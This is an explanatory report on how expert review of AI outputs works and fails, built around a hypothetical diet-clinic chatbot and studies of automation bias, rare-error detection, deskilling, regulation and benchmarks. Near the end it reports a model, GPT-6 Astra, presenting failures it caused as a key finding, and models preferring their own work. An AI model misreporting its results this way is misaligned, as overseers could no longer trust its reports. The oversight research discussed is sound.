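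The physicians' grades show how far Penda can trust this figure. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, 35% of those that ended yellow and 21% of those that ended green. For the choice of tests, the error rates were 29%, 33% and 31%, so the colour of that signal did not indicate whether the clinician had ordered the right tests. The diet clinic could use its own expert grades in the same way to find out which automatic warnings are worth watching.

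In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. Two family physicians judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had the tool, and a third decided if they disagreed. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes no effect. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

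The family physicians also graded 2,000 records, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups. Some benefits may take longer than two weeks to appear. Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

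### Mental-health conversations in ChatGPT

Random sampling hardly works when the conversations that matter are extremely rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A clinician who read 10,000 random messages would expect to find one. OpenAI therefore uses software to look for them, but their rarity also makes false positives a problem. A detector that classified 99% of both relevant and irrelevant messages correctly would still flag about 100 irrelevant messages for every relevant one.

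OpenAI describes a five-step cycle: define the possible harms, begin to measure them, have outside experts review the definitions, change the model or product, and keep measuring. The definitions are detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and how ChatGPT should respond. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal responses or rating real ones. The table shows the results for an October 2025 update to GPT-5.

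| Topic | Undesired responses, as graded by clinicians | Responses graded | Desired behaviour in automated tests | Undesired responses in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer than GPT-4o | 677 | 27% before, 92% after | 65% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% fewer than GPT-4o | 630 | 77% before, 91% after | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% fewer than GPT-4o | 507 | 50% before, 97% after | about 80% fewer |

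The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while the other two measurements compared it with the previous GPT-5, so the columns can't confirm one another. The automated tests are also biased towards the newer model. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Even a replacement that was no better overall would probably score higher on questions chosen because its predecessor had failed them. The clinicians' grades are more convincing, although the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of responses, and OpenAI ran and published the comparison itself.

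OpenAI warns that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because it keeps revising its guides and methods. Regrading stored responses would avoid part of this problem.

Reviewers can also miss a danger by reading too little of a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request may look harmless without the earlier messages, which are sometimes in a different conversation. With advice from clinicians, OpenAI had a model write short notes on earlier warning signs for ChatGPT to use. In tests spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In a milder case at the diet clinic, a patient might mention on Monday that she has stopped eating breakfast and ask on Thursday for a 1,000-calorie plan. A dietitian who grades only Thursday's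 answer would miss the connection, so the clinic should sample whole conversations.

### Writing assessments in schools

No More Marking, whose AI judges compare pupils' writing, has built expert review into its normal service. Schools that follow its advice have teachers make a tenth of the comparisons, so each assessment supplies new expert labels without a separate audit. In the assessment of 70,000 pieces, a person could recheck the 324 largest disagreements between teachers and AI judges in 11 hours, at two minutes each. These disagreements would be a good targeted sample, but rechecking them can't reveal mistakes that teachers and AI judges share.

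### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as grading students and screening job applicants, and products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices that an outside body has to assess. The diet chatbot might belong to the second group if it counts as a medical device, for example because it advises on insulin.

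The European Commission's *Article 14* page describes a duty that falls mainly on the maker. The system must allow the people overseeing it to understand what it can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the system too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that this oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data, are applied. A clinic therefore can't use its dietitians' oversight as an excuse for an unreliable chatbot.

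The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A dietitian who can grade answers but can't get the chatbot switched off would hardly have that authority. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and stop using it. Neither article specifies how many outputs experts should read or how closely they should agree.

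These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. A system already in use by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation also relaxed a duty that applies to all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

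### Where US regulators stand

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far suggested monitoring AI in use more often than it has required it. In draft guidance quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, it advises manufacturers that in general they "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, but apparently none that uses generative AI.

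The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and invited comments until 19 October 2026. The FDA reasoned that such a device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for traditional testing to be practical (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). The paper's options, which are close to the clinic's routine, include clinicians' review of samples from real use, repeated benchmark tests against thresholds set in advance, and monitoring for declining performance (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The paper also raises the problem of a model developer changing the model inside someone else's device, and suggests a voluntary programme in which developers would give the FDA confidential information about their models.

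There is disagreement over who would have to do this work. Crowell & Moring's *FDA seeks input on real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices* explains that in September 2025 the FDA asked how to measure AI devices in real use and what should trigger a reassessment. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting once devices are on the market, while medical groups thought manufacturers should be responsible for it. Device companies opposed a monitoring requirement for all products and asked the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

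## What makes expert supervision fail?

The clinic's review routine depends on the dietitians understanding what they are grading, noticing the faults and being able to get them fixed. Any of these can fail even if they are excellent dietitians.

### The experts behind a teaching chatbot

For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, a researcher spent 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 with three developers building a chatbot at a private US university to advise lecturers on their teaching. The experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre, who give this advice in person.

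The developers first wanted to record real consultations, but recording might have discouraged lecturers from coming. They staged a few conversations instead, but the transcripts took too much work to clean. They then built a simulator in which an AI model played a lecturer with a problem and the expert typed advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, produced over 130 dialogues. One expert could do only two or three at a sitting before the problems began to repeat. The dialogues were too few to train a model, so the team used software to expand them into 1,000 artificial ones, which they did not have time to check before using.

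The developers drafted criteria for a judge model to use in grading the chatbot, then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to improve them. Some experts kept thinking about what they wanted from the chatbot instead of how to improve the judge's criteria. They also couldn't see how rewording a criterion would change the judge's scores, and they made only minor edits.

The developers then asked experts to grade whole conversations by deciding which criteria applied, giving ratings and justifying them. This was so tedious that the developers took over, confident that the workshops had taught them how the experts would judge. They adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' grades and their own. The judge was therefore partly tuned to match the grades of people who, as one of them admitted, were not experts in teaching. The developers also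 suspected that a criterion was unimportant if most answers scored perfectly on it. At the diet clinic, the same reasoning could lead developers to drop the rule on low readings.

The study followed one small team and ended before the chatbot went into use, so we don't know whether lecturers got worse advice as a result. As a remedy, one expert suggested showing the judge's new scores as soon as someone edits a criterion. The team did not try this, but the clinic easily could, since its engineer should regrade stored answers after every edit anyway. The clinic would only need to show the dietitian the changed verdicts while she is still working on the wording.

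### Accepting the AI's mistakes

Automation bias can lead experts to accept mistakes they would have noticed on their own. At the clinic, it could affect a dietitian who approves the chatbot's draft meal plans, or one who can see a judge model's verdict while she grades.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the group given flawed advice was right on only about 62% of the other three.

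All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, that the trial had no untrained group. The training may therefore have helped, but it wasn't enough.

Professional experience also only partly protects people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

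| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A real product would make far fewer mistakes, and no patient depended on these ratings. People also defer to other people. In another experiment Sánchez cites, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

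Some studies report much lower rates. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists were misled by a wrong AI suggestion in only 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%). But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so about one in ten of its mistakes misled them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images before and after seeing AI advice. Wrong advice made them abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), while good advice made them correct a mistake in 29. A rate calculated over all cases depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. To find out whether its dietitians are careful, the clinic needs to know what share of the AI's mistakes they accept.

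### Judging first, and other remedies

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out conditions for effective human review, recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students, classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy over four successive blocks of ten recordings was 90%, 60%, 50% and 0%.

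The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the answer first.

Few real systems would collapse this quickly, but one result is useful to the clinic. The damage came when participants revised their judgements after seeing the AI's answer. Their initial judgements did not get significantly worse. The clinic should therefore keep a dietitian's first grade as the expert label, even if she changes her mind after seeing the judge model's verdict. If her first grade and the model's verdict disagree, a colleague who has seen neither can read the answer.

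Warnings about individual cases have worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings by three other language models. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The clinic could try similar warnings for draft meal plans, but if all the models overlook the same error, a green light may make the dietitian less careful.

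Despite these problems, human review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of research on automatic note-taking in health care, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Sánchez cites a small study in which breast-screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% when they used an AI that had failed to mark them. A dietitian who sees that the judge has passed an answer may likewise stop looking for what the answer left out.

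### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A dietitian who has just read 100 harmless answers expects the next one to be harmless too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured the effect of such expectations in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's radiologists, where about 1% of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work.

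The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers, but laboratory experiments show the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites one in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report one. These experiments used images, so the percentages may not apply to reading text, but a dietitian looking for the one answer in several hundred that recommends extra insulin has a similar problem.

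People can also become too strict when faults are rare. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of identity checks, describes an experiment in which people began to call purple dots blue once blue dots became scarce. If the chatbot improves, the dietitians might similarly begin to fail answers for trivial faults. The old answers that the clinic mixes into each batch would reveal this change.

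### Planting errors

To help screeners catch rare threats, many airports project stored images of guns or bombs onto the X-rays of real luggage (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The software tells screeners at once when they have found a fake threat. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners who fall below a set standard have to take more training.

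The evidence that planted targets help people find real ones is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes laboratory tests of seven possible remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that improved the detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. At the clinic, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a colleague's time, so it would be worth accepting more of them to catch dangerous advice. Shuffling targeted answers into the random sample may already help a little, because the dietitians then see more bad answers.

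Feedback seems to change how readily people raise an alarm, which isn't always an improvement. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people flag too many mammograms. The study of identity checks did not support feedback as a remedy.

Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring how much the dietitians miss. Suppose the engineer adds 30 answers with dangerous advice to the dietitians' batches over several months, and they catch 21, or about 70%. The rule of three gave an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of dangerous advice after the dietitians found none in 300 random answers, but that assumed perfect graders. With a catch rate of 70%, the limit is about 1.4%. Like the targeted answers, the planted ones stay out of the pass rate, and the engineer has to make sure that no patient receives one.

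*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the measured catch rate applies only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. An engineer who plants only wrong doses does not learn whether the dietitians would notice that an answer encourages an eating disorder. Adding real failures from complaints and other clinics would broaden the test.

### Does using AI erode the skill to check it?

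If software does most of their work, experts may lose the skill they need to judge it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in four Polish centres, which Sánchez reviews. The centres had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after, 1,443 in total, all by 19 experienced doctors. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so the season or a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

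A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors found them in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

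Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the AI. Their trial could also have missed a modest effect, particularly because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

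Learning with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

The evidence for a lasting loss is therefore weak, and finding a polyp is a different skill from judging advice. The clinic's dietitians also advise patients themselves for most of the week, which should keep them in practice. Someone employed only to review AI output would be at greater risk of losing the skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* adds the economic concern that people gain less from keeping up their own ability to check as automated checking improves, even though they will need it when the automated check fails.

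*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends scheduled practice without AI and regular tests of how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided. An organisation could also rotate staff between reviewing and ordinary professional work. None of the colonoscopy studies tested either idea, though the Norwegian result gives some hope that a period without AI would be enough to restore lost skill. At the clinic, each dietitian could answer ten patients' questions a month before reading the chatbot's answers. This would keep her in practice and produce human answers to compare with the chatbot's.

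### Time

An employer may introduce AI to save experts' time and then leave them too little time to check the results. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* describes a study in which 7% of AI-drafted replies to patients would have been unsafe to send unedited. Someone therefore has to read every draft carefully, even though most are safe.

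Checking AI-drafted replies to patients can use up the time the drafts were meant to save. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received. The software wrote a draft for every message, even though 80% of the messages got no reply, so staff had more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which covers an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, reports that errors in drafts can cost doctors time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across real-world pilots, although many clinicians felt their workload was lighter.

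Time pressure can make experts' mistakes worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that it did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, but it did move the experts' estimates further from the truth.

The usual proposal is protected time, meaning hours in the rota that nobody can fill with appointments, but none of these studies tested it. The clinic can at least check whether it has allowed enough time by comparing how long the dietitians take to grade each answer with how long a careful reading takes, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests. If reading an answer carefully takes three minutes and the median grade takes 40 seconds, the clinic should not rely on the grades.

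### Pay, ownership and the fear of replacement

The consultants who helped with the teaching chatbot were paid hourly, but they also took part because they were curious about AI. One wanted to be able to recommend the tool to lecturers from firsthand knowledge. They trusted the project because their own university ran it, and they would have been less comfortable helping a company.

They also worried about what would happen to their knowledge. One consultant described typing in "all my tips and tricks" for a system that was "trying to take my job". Most thought the chatbot couldn't replace them, partly because lecturers confide in them about problems that could harm their careers. But once the team had used their advice to generate artificial dialogues and train a model, nobody could easily trace which expert had contributed what. Unlike an inventor, who can patent a process and collect royalties,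 these experts had no control over later uses of their work.

An expert with such worries has a reason to hold back her best knowledge or grade harshly, although the study doesn't report that anyone did. It recommends consent forms that state whether contributions will be used for training, evaluation or deployment. It also suggests agreements that limit use, for example to one organisation, and rewards such as authorship or shared rights in the resulting system. Nobody has tested whether these measures improve the experts' work. They also leave open whether experts will lose their jobs. If the clinic intends to replace a dietitian with the chatbot, it should tell the dietitians before asking them to improve the chatbot.

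### Reviewers who cannot stop the system

A dietitian who reports the same fault three months in a row and sees no change will probably stop reporting it. The experts in the university project could propose criteria, but the developers decided which ones to keep and when the chatbot was good enough. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers be independent of the team that builds or runs the system. It also proposes checking whether reviewers ever overrule the machine, because one who never does so despite its known error rate isn't really reviewing. If 5% of 400 draft meal plans contain errors and the dietitian changes none of them, about 20 faulty plans have reached patients. She may have overlooked the errors or learned that objecting is pointless.

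Accountability may also affect how carefully people check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. But an organisation can't simply make its reviewers responsible for every failure. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are often better placed than a busy doctor to notice a system getting worse, because they can track its results across many patients. The dietitians therefore need to see the monthly figures as well as individual answers.

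The remedy is to give reviewers the authority to halt the system, which European law will require for high-risk uses. None of these studies tested whether this authority makes a system safer. At the clinic, any dietitian could be allowed to block a topic immediately, while unblocking it would require both an engineer and a second dietitian. The clinic should also test this before an emergency by asking a dietitian to block a harmless topic and timing how long the chatbot keeps answering questions about it.

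## Do metrics built on expert judgement measure what matters?

Even if the clinic's dietitians read carefully, agree with one another and can stop the chatbot, their grades could still be wrong, because a whole profession can share a mistaken belief. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to children under three who were at high risk of allergy. Almost all dietitians grading a chatbot a few years later would probably have failed an answer that recommended peanut for a baby with severe eczema. In *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*, Du Toit and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 640 high-risk infants to eat peanut regularly or avoid it. At age five, 17.2% of the children in the avoidance group were allergic to peanut, compared with 3.2% of those in the other group.

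### Agreement and accuracy

HealthBench's only standard of truth is physicians' opinions, and OpenAI validated its judge, GPT-4.1, only against those opinions. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, show that this validation is weak evidence of accuracy. They examined the 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians had each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors.

| | Both physicians say yes | Physicians split | Both physicians say no |
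|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 says yes | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1 says no | 221 | 208 | 205 |

The two physicians and GPT-4.1 all gave the same verdict in 3,380 cases, or 66%. The table doesn't show who was right in the other cases. If the unanimous verdicts are right and GPT-4.1 is wrong in all the other cases, GPT-4.1 is 66% accurate and the physicians are about 88% accurate. If GPT-4.1 is right in every case, the physicians are about 79% accurate.

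Neither extreme is likely, and some of the unanimous verdicts could be wrong too. To find out who is more accurate, someone has to check a sample of the answers against evidence independent of the graders. A dietitian with access to the research literature could check 20 factual claims in an afternoon.

### Where expert grades deserve the most weight

Daniel Kahneman studied how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other experts whose intuition served them well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for visible cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses can meet both conditions when they recognise a serious infection in a premature baby before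 test results arrive. People who pick shares or forecast distant political events generally don't, however confident they feel.

One person can meet the conditions for some judgements and not for others, so it makes more sense to weight grades by task than by profession. Applying the two conditions to a few tasks gives roughly this result:

| Judgement | Is the environment regular? | Feedback | Weight of an expert's quick grade |
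|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian: will this snack raise a low blood sugar reading in time? | Yes | A new reading within 15 minutes | High |
| Lawyer: does this filing meet the court's formal rules? | Yes | The court rejects faulty filings | High |
| Teacher: will this pupil understand the explanation? | Fairly | The pupil's next attempt | Fairly high |
| Dietitian: will this patient keep to the meal plan for a year? | Less so | Late, and missing for patients who don't return | Low |
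| Lawyer: will this argument win the case? | Less so | Late, and only for the argument that the lawyer used | Low |

Feedback about treatment is less informative than it looks. Kaul and Khurshid point out that doctors see how patients fare under the treatment they received, but not how the same patients would have fared under another. A patient who recovers might have recovered anyway. The dietitians also face the problem that people who give up on a meal plan may stop coming to appointments, which makes the plans look better than they are.

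A low weight does not mean that a layperson or a language model would grade better. Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern quick intuition, and a dietitian who looks up studies of which diets people stick to isn't relying on intuition alone. So the clinic should allow more time for these grades and ask for sources. For some qualities, such as empathy, there may be no fact that makes an expert's grade right or wrong, and Kaul and Khurshid accept that people have the final say. But those people could include patients, who know better than a dietitian whether an answer frightened them.

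### Guidelines or expert opinion

*Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (Mutisya et al., 2025) argues that HealthBench relies too much on individual physicians' opinions. Criteria based on opinion can turn one doctor's or region's habits into a standard for everyone. The paper proposes linking each criterion to a specific version of a clinical practice guideline, a set of recommendations that a medical body publishes after reviewing research, and giving more weight to criteria with stronger evidence. Borgohain and Mariathas cite the paper as also suggesting that relying on opinion may increase disagreement between physicians.

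*GAPS* (2025) similarly complains that physicians wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent reason for prioritising one over another, so different questions may have different standards. It instead generates criteria automatically from guidelines. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* links its criteria to their sources in detail. The criteria draw on about 40,000 documents, sorted into three tiers with current guidelines at the top and textbooks at the bottom. For each medical claim, the benchmark records the exact passage behind it, the document's year and version, and the patients and region it applies to. With these records, a clinic could have found every criterion based on the old peanut advice as soon as the advice changed.

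The same episode shows the weakness of the proposal, because the official recommendation was wrong too. Kaul and Khurshid also doubt guidelines because they take years to write, and so go out of date, and because they have to be simple enough for people to follow. In one of their examples, an 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet, a side effect of diltiazem, and was taking furosemide to treat the swelling. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, which worked. OpenEvidence, the AI tool for doctors, recommended more furosemide and described its answer as guideline-directed. The researchers chose this single case to make their point, so it doesn't show how often guidelines mislead.

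Experts may already rely on guidelines more than Mutisya and colleagues fear. Kaul and Khurshid examined HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark with 525 conversations started by health professionals. They traced about 86% of the clinicians' criteria on medical facts and decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Yet large studies of actual care suggest that doctors follow guidelines only 55–60% of the time. Poor practice surely explains some of this gap, but Kaul and Khurshid also cite a study in which physicians seemed to follow guidelines less when the patient was a member of their family, which suggests that some departures are deliberate. If so, experts asked to write criteria may copy the official advice and leave out the judgement that the clinic wanted.

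Many criteria are not based on any guideline. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the wording of HealthBench's most widely shared criteria. The models classed about 70% of it as normative, meaning that it calls for a value judgement rather than a check of facts or procedure. The models agreed only moderately with each other, so the figure is rough.

The two sides are closer than they appear, because Mutisya and colleagues would keep physicians involved and allow exceptions to guidelines. The clinic can do the same by recording a source and its date for every factual criterion. A dietitian who thinks the source is wrong for a certain kind of patient can then write an exception and explain why.

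### Few studies measure outcomes

The best way to check expert grades would be to see whether patients, pupils or clients do better when experts give higher scores. Few medical studies allow this. Kaul and Khurshid started from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, of which 789 at least nominally concerned treatment. In 702 of these, guidelines or human opinion defined the right answer. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable treatment benchmarks that used what happened to real patients.

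The trial of AI Consult in Kenya is rare in having measured both physicians' ratings and patient outcomes. The ratings were clearly higher with the tool, but the result for treatment failures was inconclusive, so the trial can't show whether better ratings meant better health.

Students can do better work with AI while learning less. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that teachers had helped design to give hints, or without AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems but did 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. The version with hints largely avoided this harm. A teacher who graded the ordinary chatbot's answers only for correctness and clarity could have given it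 high marks.

Law poses an additional difficulty because a court hears each case only once. A good brief can lose because the facts favour the other side, so a study would need many similar cases before it could infer much about the quality of the writing from the results.

Measuring something closer to the outcome doesn't always solve the problem either. The studies of doctors' skill in the previous section counted how often doctors found growths in the bowel. Kaul and Khurshid note that finding as many as possible isn't necessarily best for patients, because some growths would never cause harm and removing them carries risks. They recommend testing whether AI models can predict the results of randomised trials, which would provide an answer independent of opinion. But trials mostly measure average effects, and they often exclude the complicated patients about whom doctors most need advice.

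The diet clinic could run its own small trial. Suppose 20% of patients who report a low reading have another low reading within a day, and a new version of the chatbot might reduce this to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the clinic would need about 900 patients in each group. With 100 such questions a month, the trial would take a year and a half. The clinic will still need the dietitians' grades because they are available every month, but it can also phone a sample of patients to ask what they did after reading the answer. If many patients misunderstand answers that the dietitians passed, the rubric is missing something.

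### When the system writes better answers than the expert

An expert's authority to grade a model seems to rest on being able to do the work better than the model. An experiment with HealthBench suggests that physicians may no longer have this advantage in writing medical answers. OpenAI had physicians answer some of the benchmark's conversations, either unaided or with models' answers that they could edit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the physicians' unaided answers scored lowest. Editing raised the scores of answers from September 2024 models, but not of those from the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

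The comparison has several limits. Doctors don't normally answer patients in long chat messages, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the task suited the models. GPT-4.1 scored the answers and was also one of the models tested. And because the rubrics reward coverage, a physician who deletes three paragraphs that a worried patient doesn't need may improve the answer but lower its score. The physicians may have had nothing useful to add, or they may have made improvements that the rubrics didn't measure. A blind comparison of the edited and original answers by other physicians would help show which explanation is right. The question matters more now because current models are much stronger than those of April 2025.

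The dietitians could find faults in the chatbot's answers even if they could not write better ones, much as an editor can improve a novel she could not have written. But their objections become less reliable as the chatbot improves. If a dietitian fails 90% of bad answers and mistakenly fails 5% of good ones, then as bad answers become rarer, a larger share of the answers she fails will be good.

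| Share of answers that are bad | Bad answers she fails, per 100 | Good answers she fails, per 100 | Share of her fails that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| 2% | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% |

Her skill is the same in both rows. In the second row, an engineer who tried to fix every answer she failed would mostly be changing good ones. The clinic should then ask her to support each fail with a source or a second opinion, and treat her fails as doubts to investigate rather than as the standard.

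### Expert standards at Epoch AI

Much professional work has not reached this point, and expert grades can reveal differences that benchmarks hide. Epoch AI, a research group tracking AI progress, tests models on tasks from its own work. In a first round in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff based the rubrics on the requirements human employees have to meet, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task to a model.

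In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They still count this as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who checked only whether the report had a clear finding would have given it credit.

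*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results for newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but when graded by hand against the employee standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the full standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to leave this kind of grading to them.

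An organisation choosing between the two by the index would have had no reason to prefer either. For Epoch's work, the 17-point gap is clearly more useful than the index. It may not hold for other employers, because the tasks are few and come from one small research group whose staff also set the standard. The gap also measures whether the work satisfies Epoch, not whether it makes Epoch's research more accurate.

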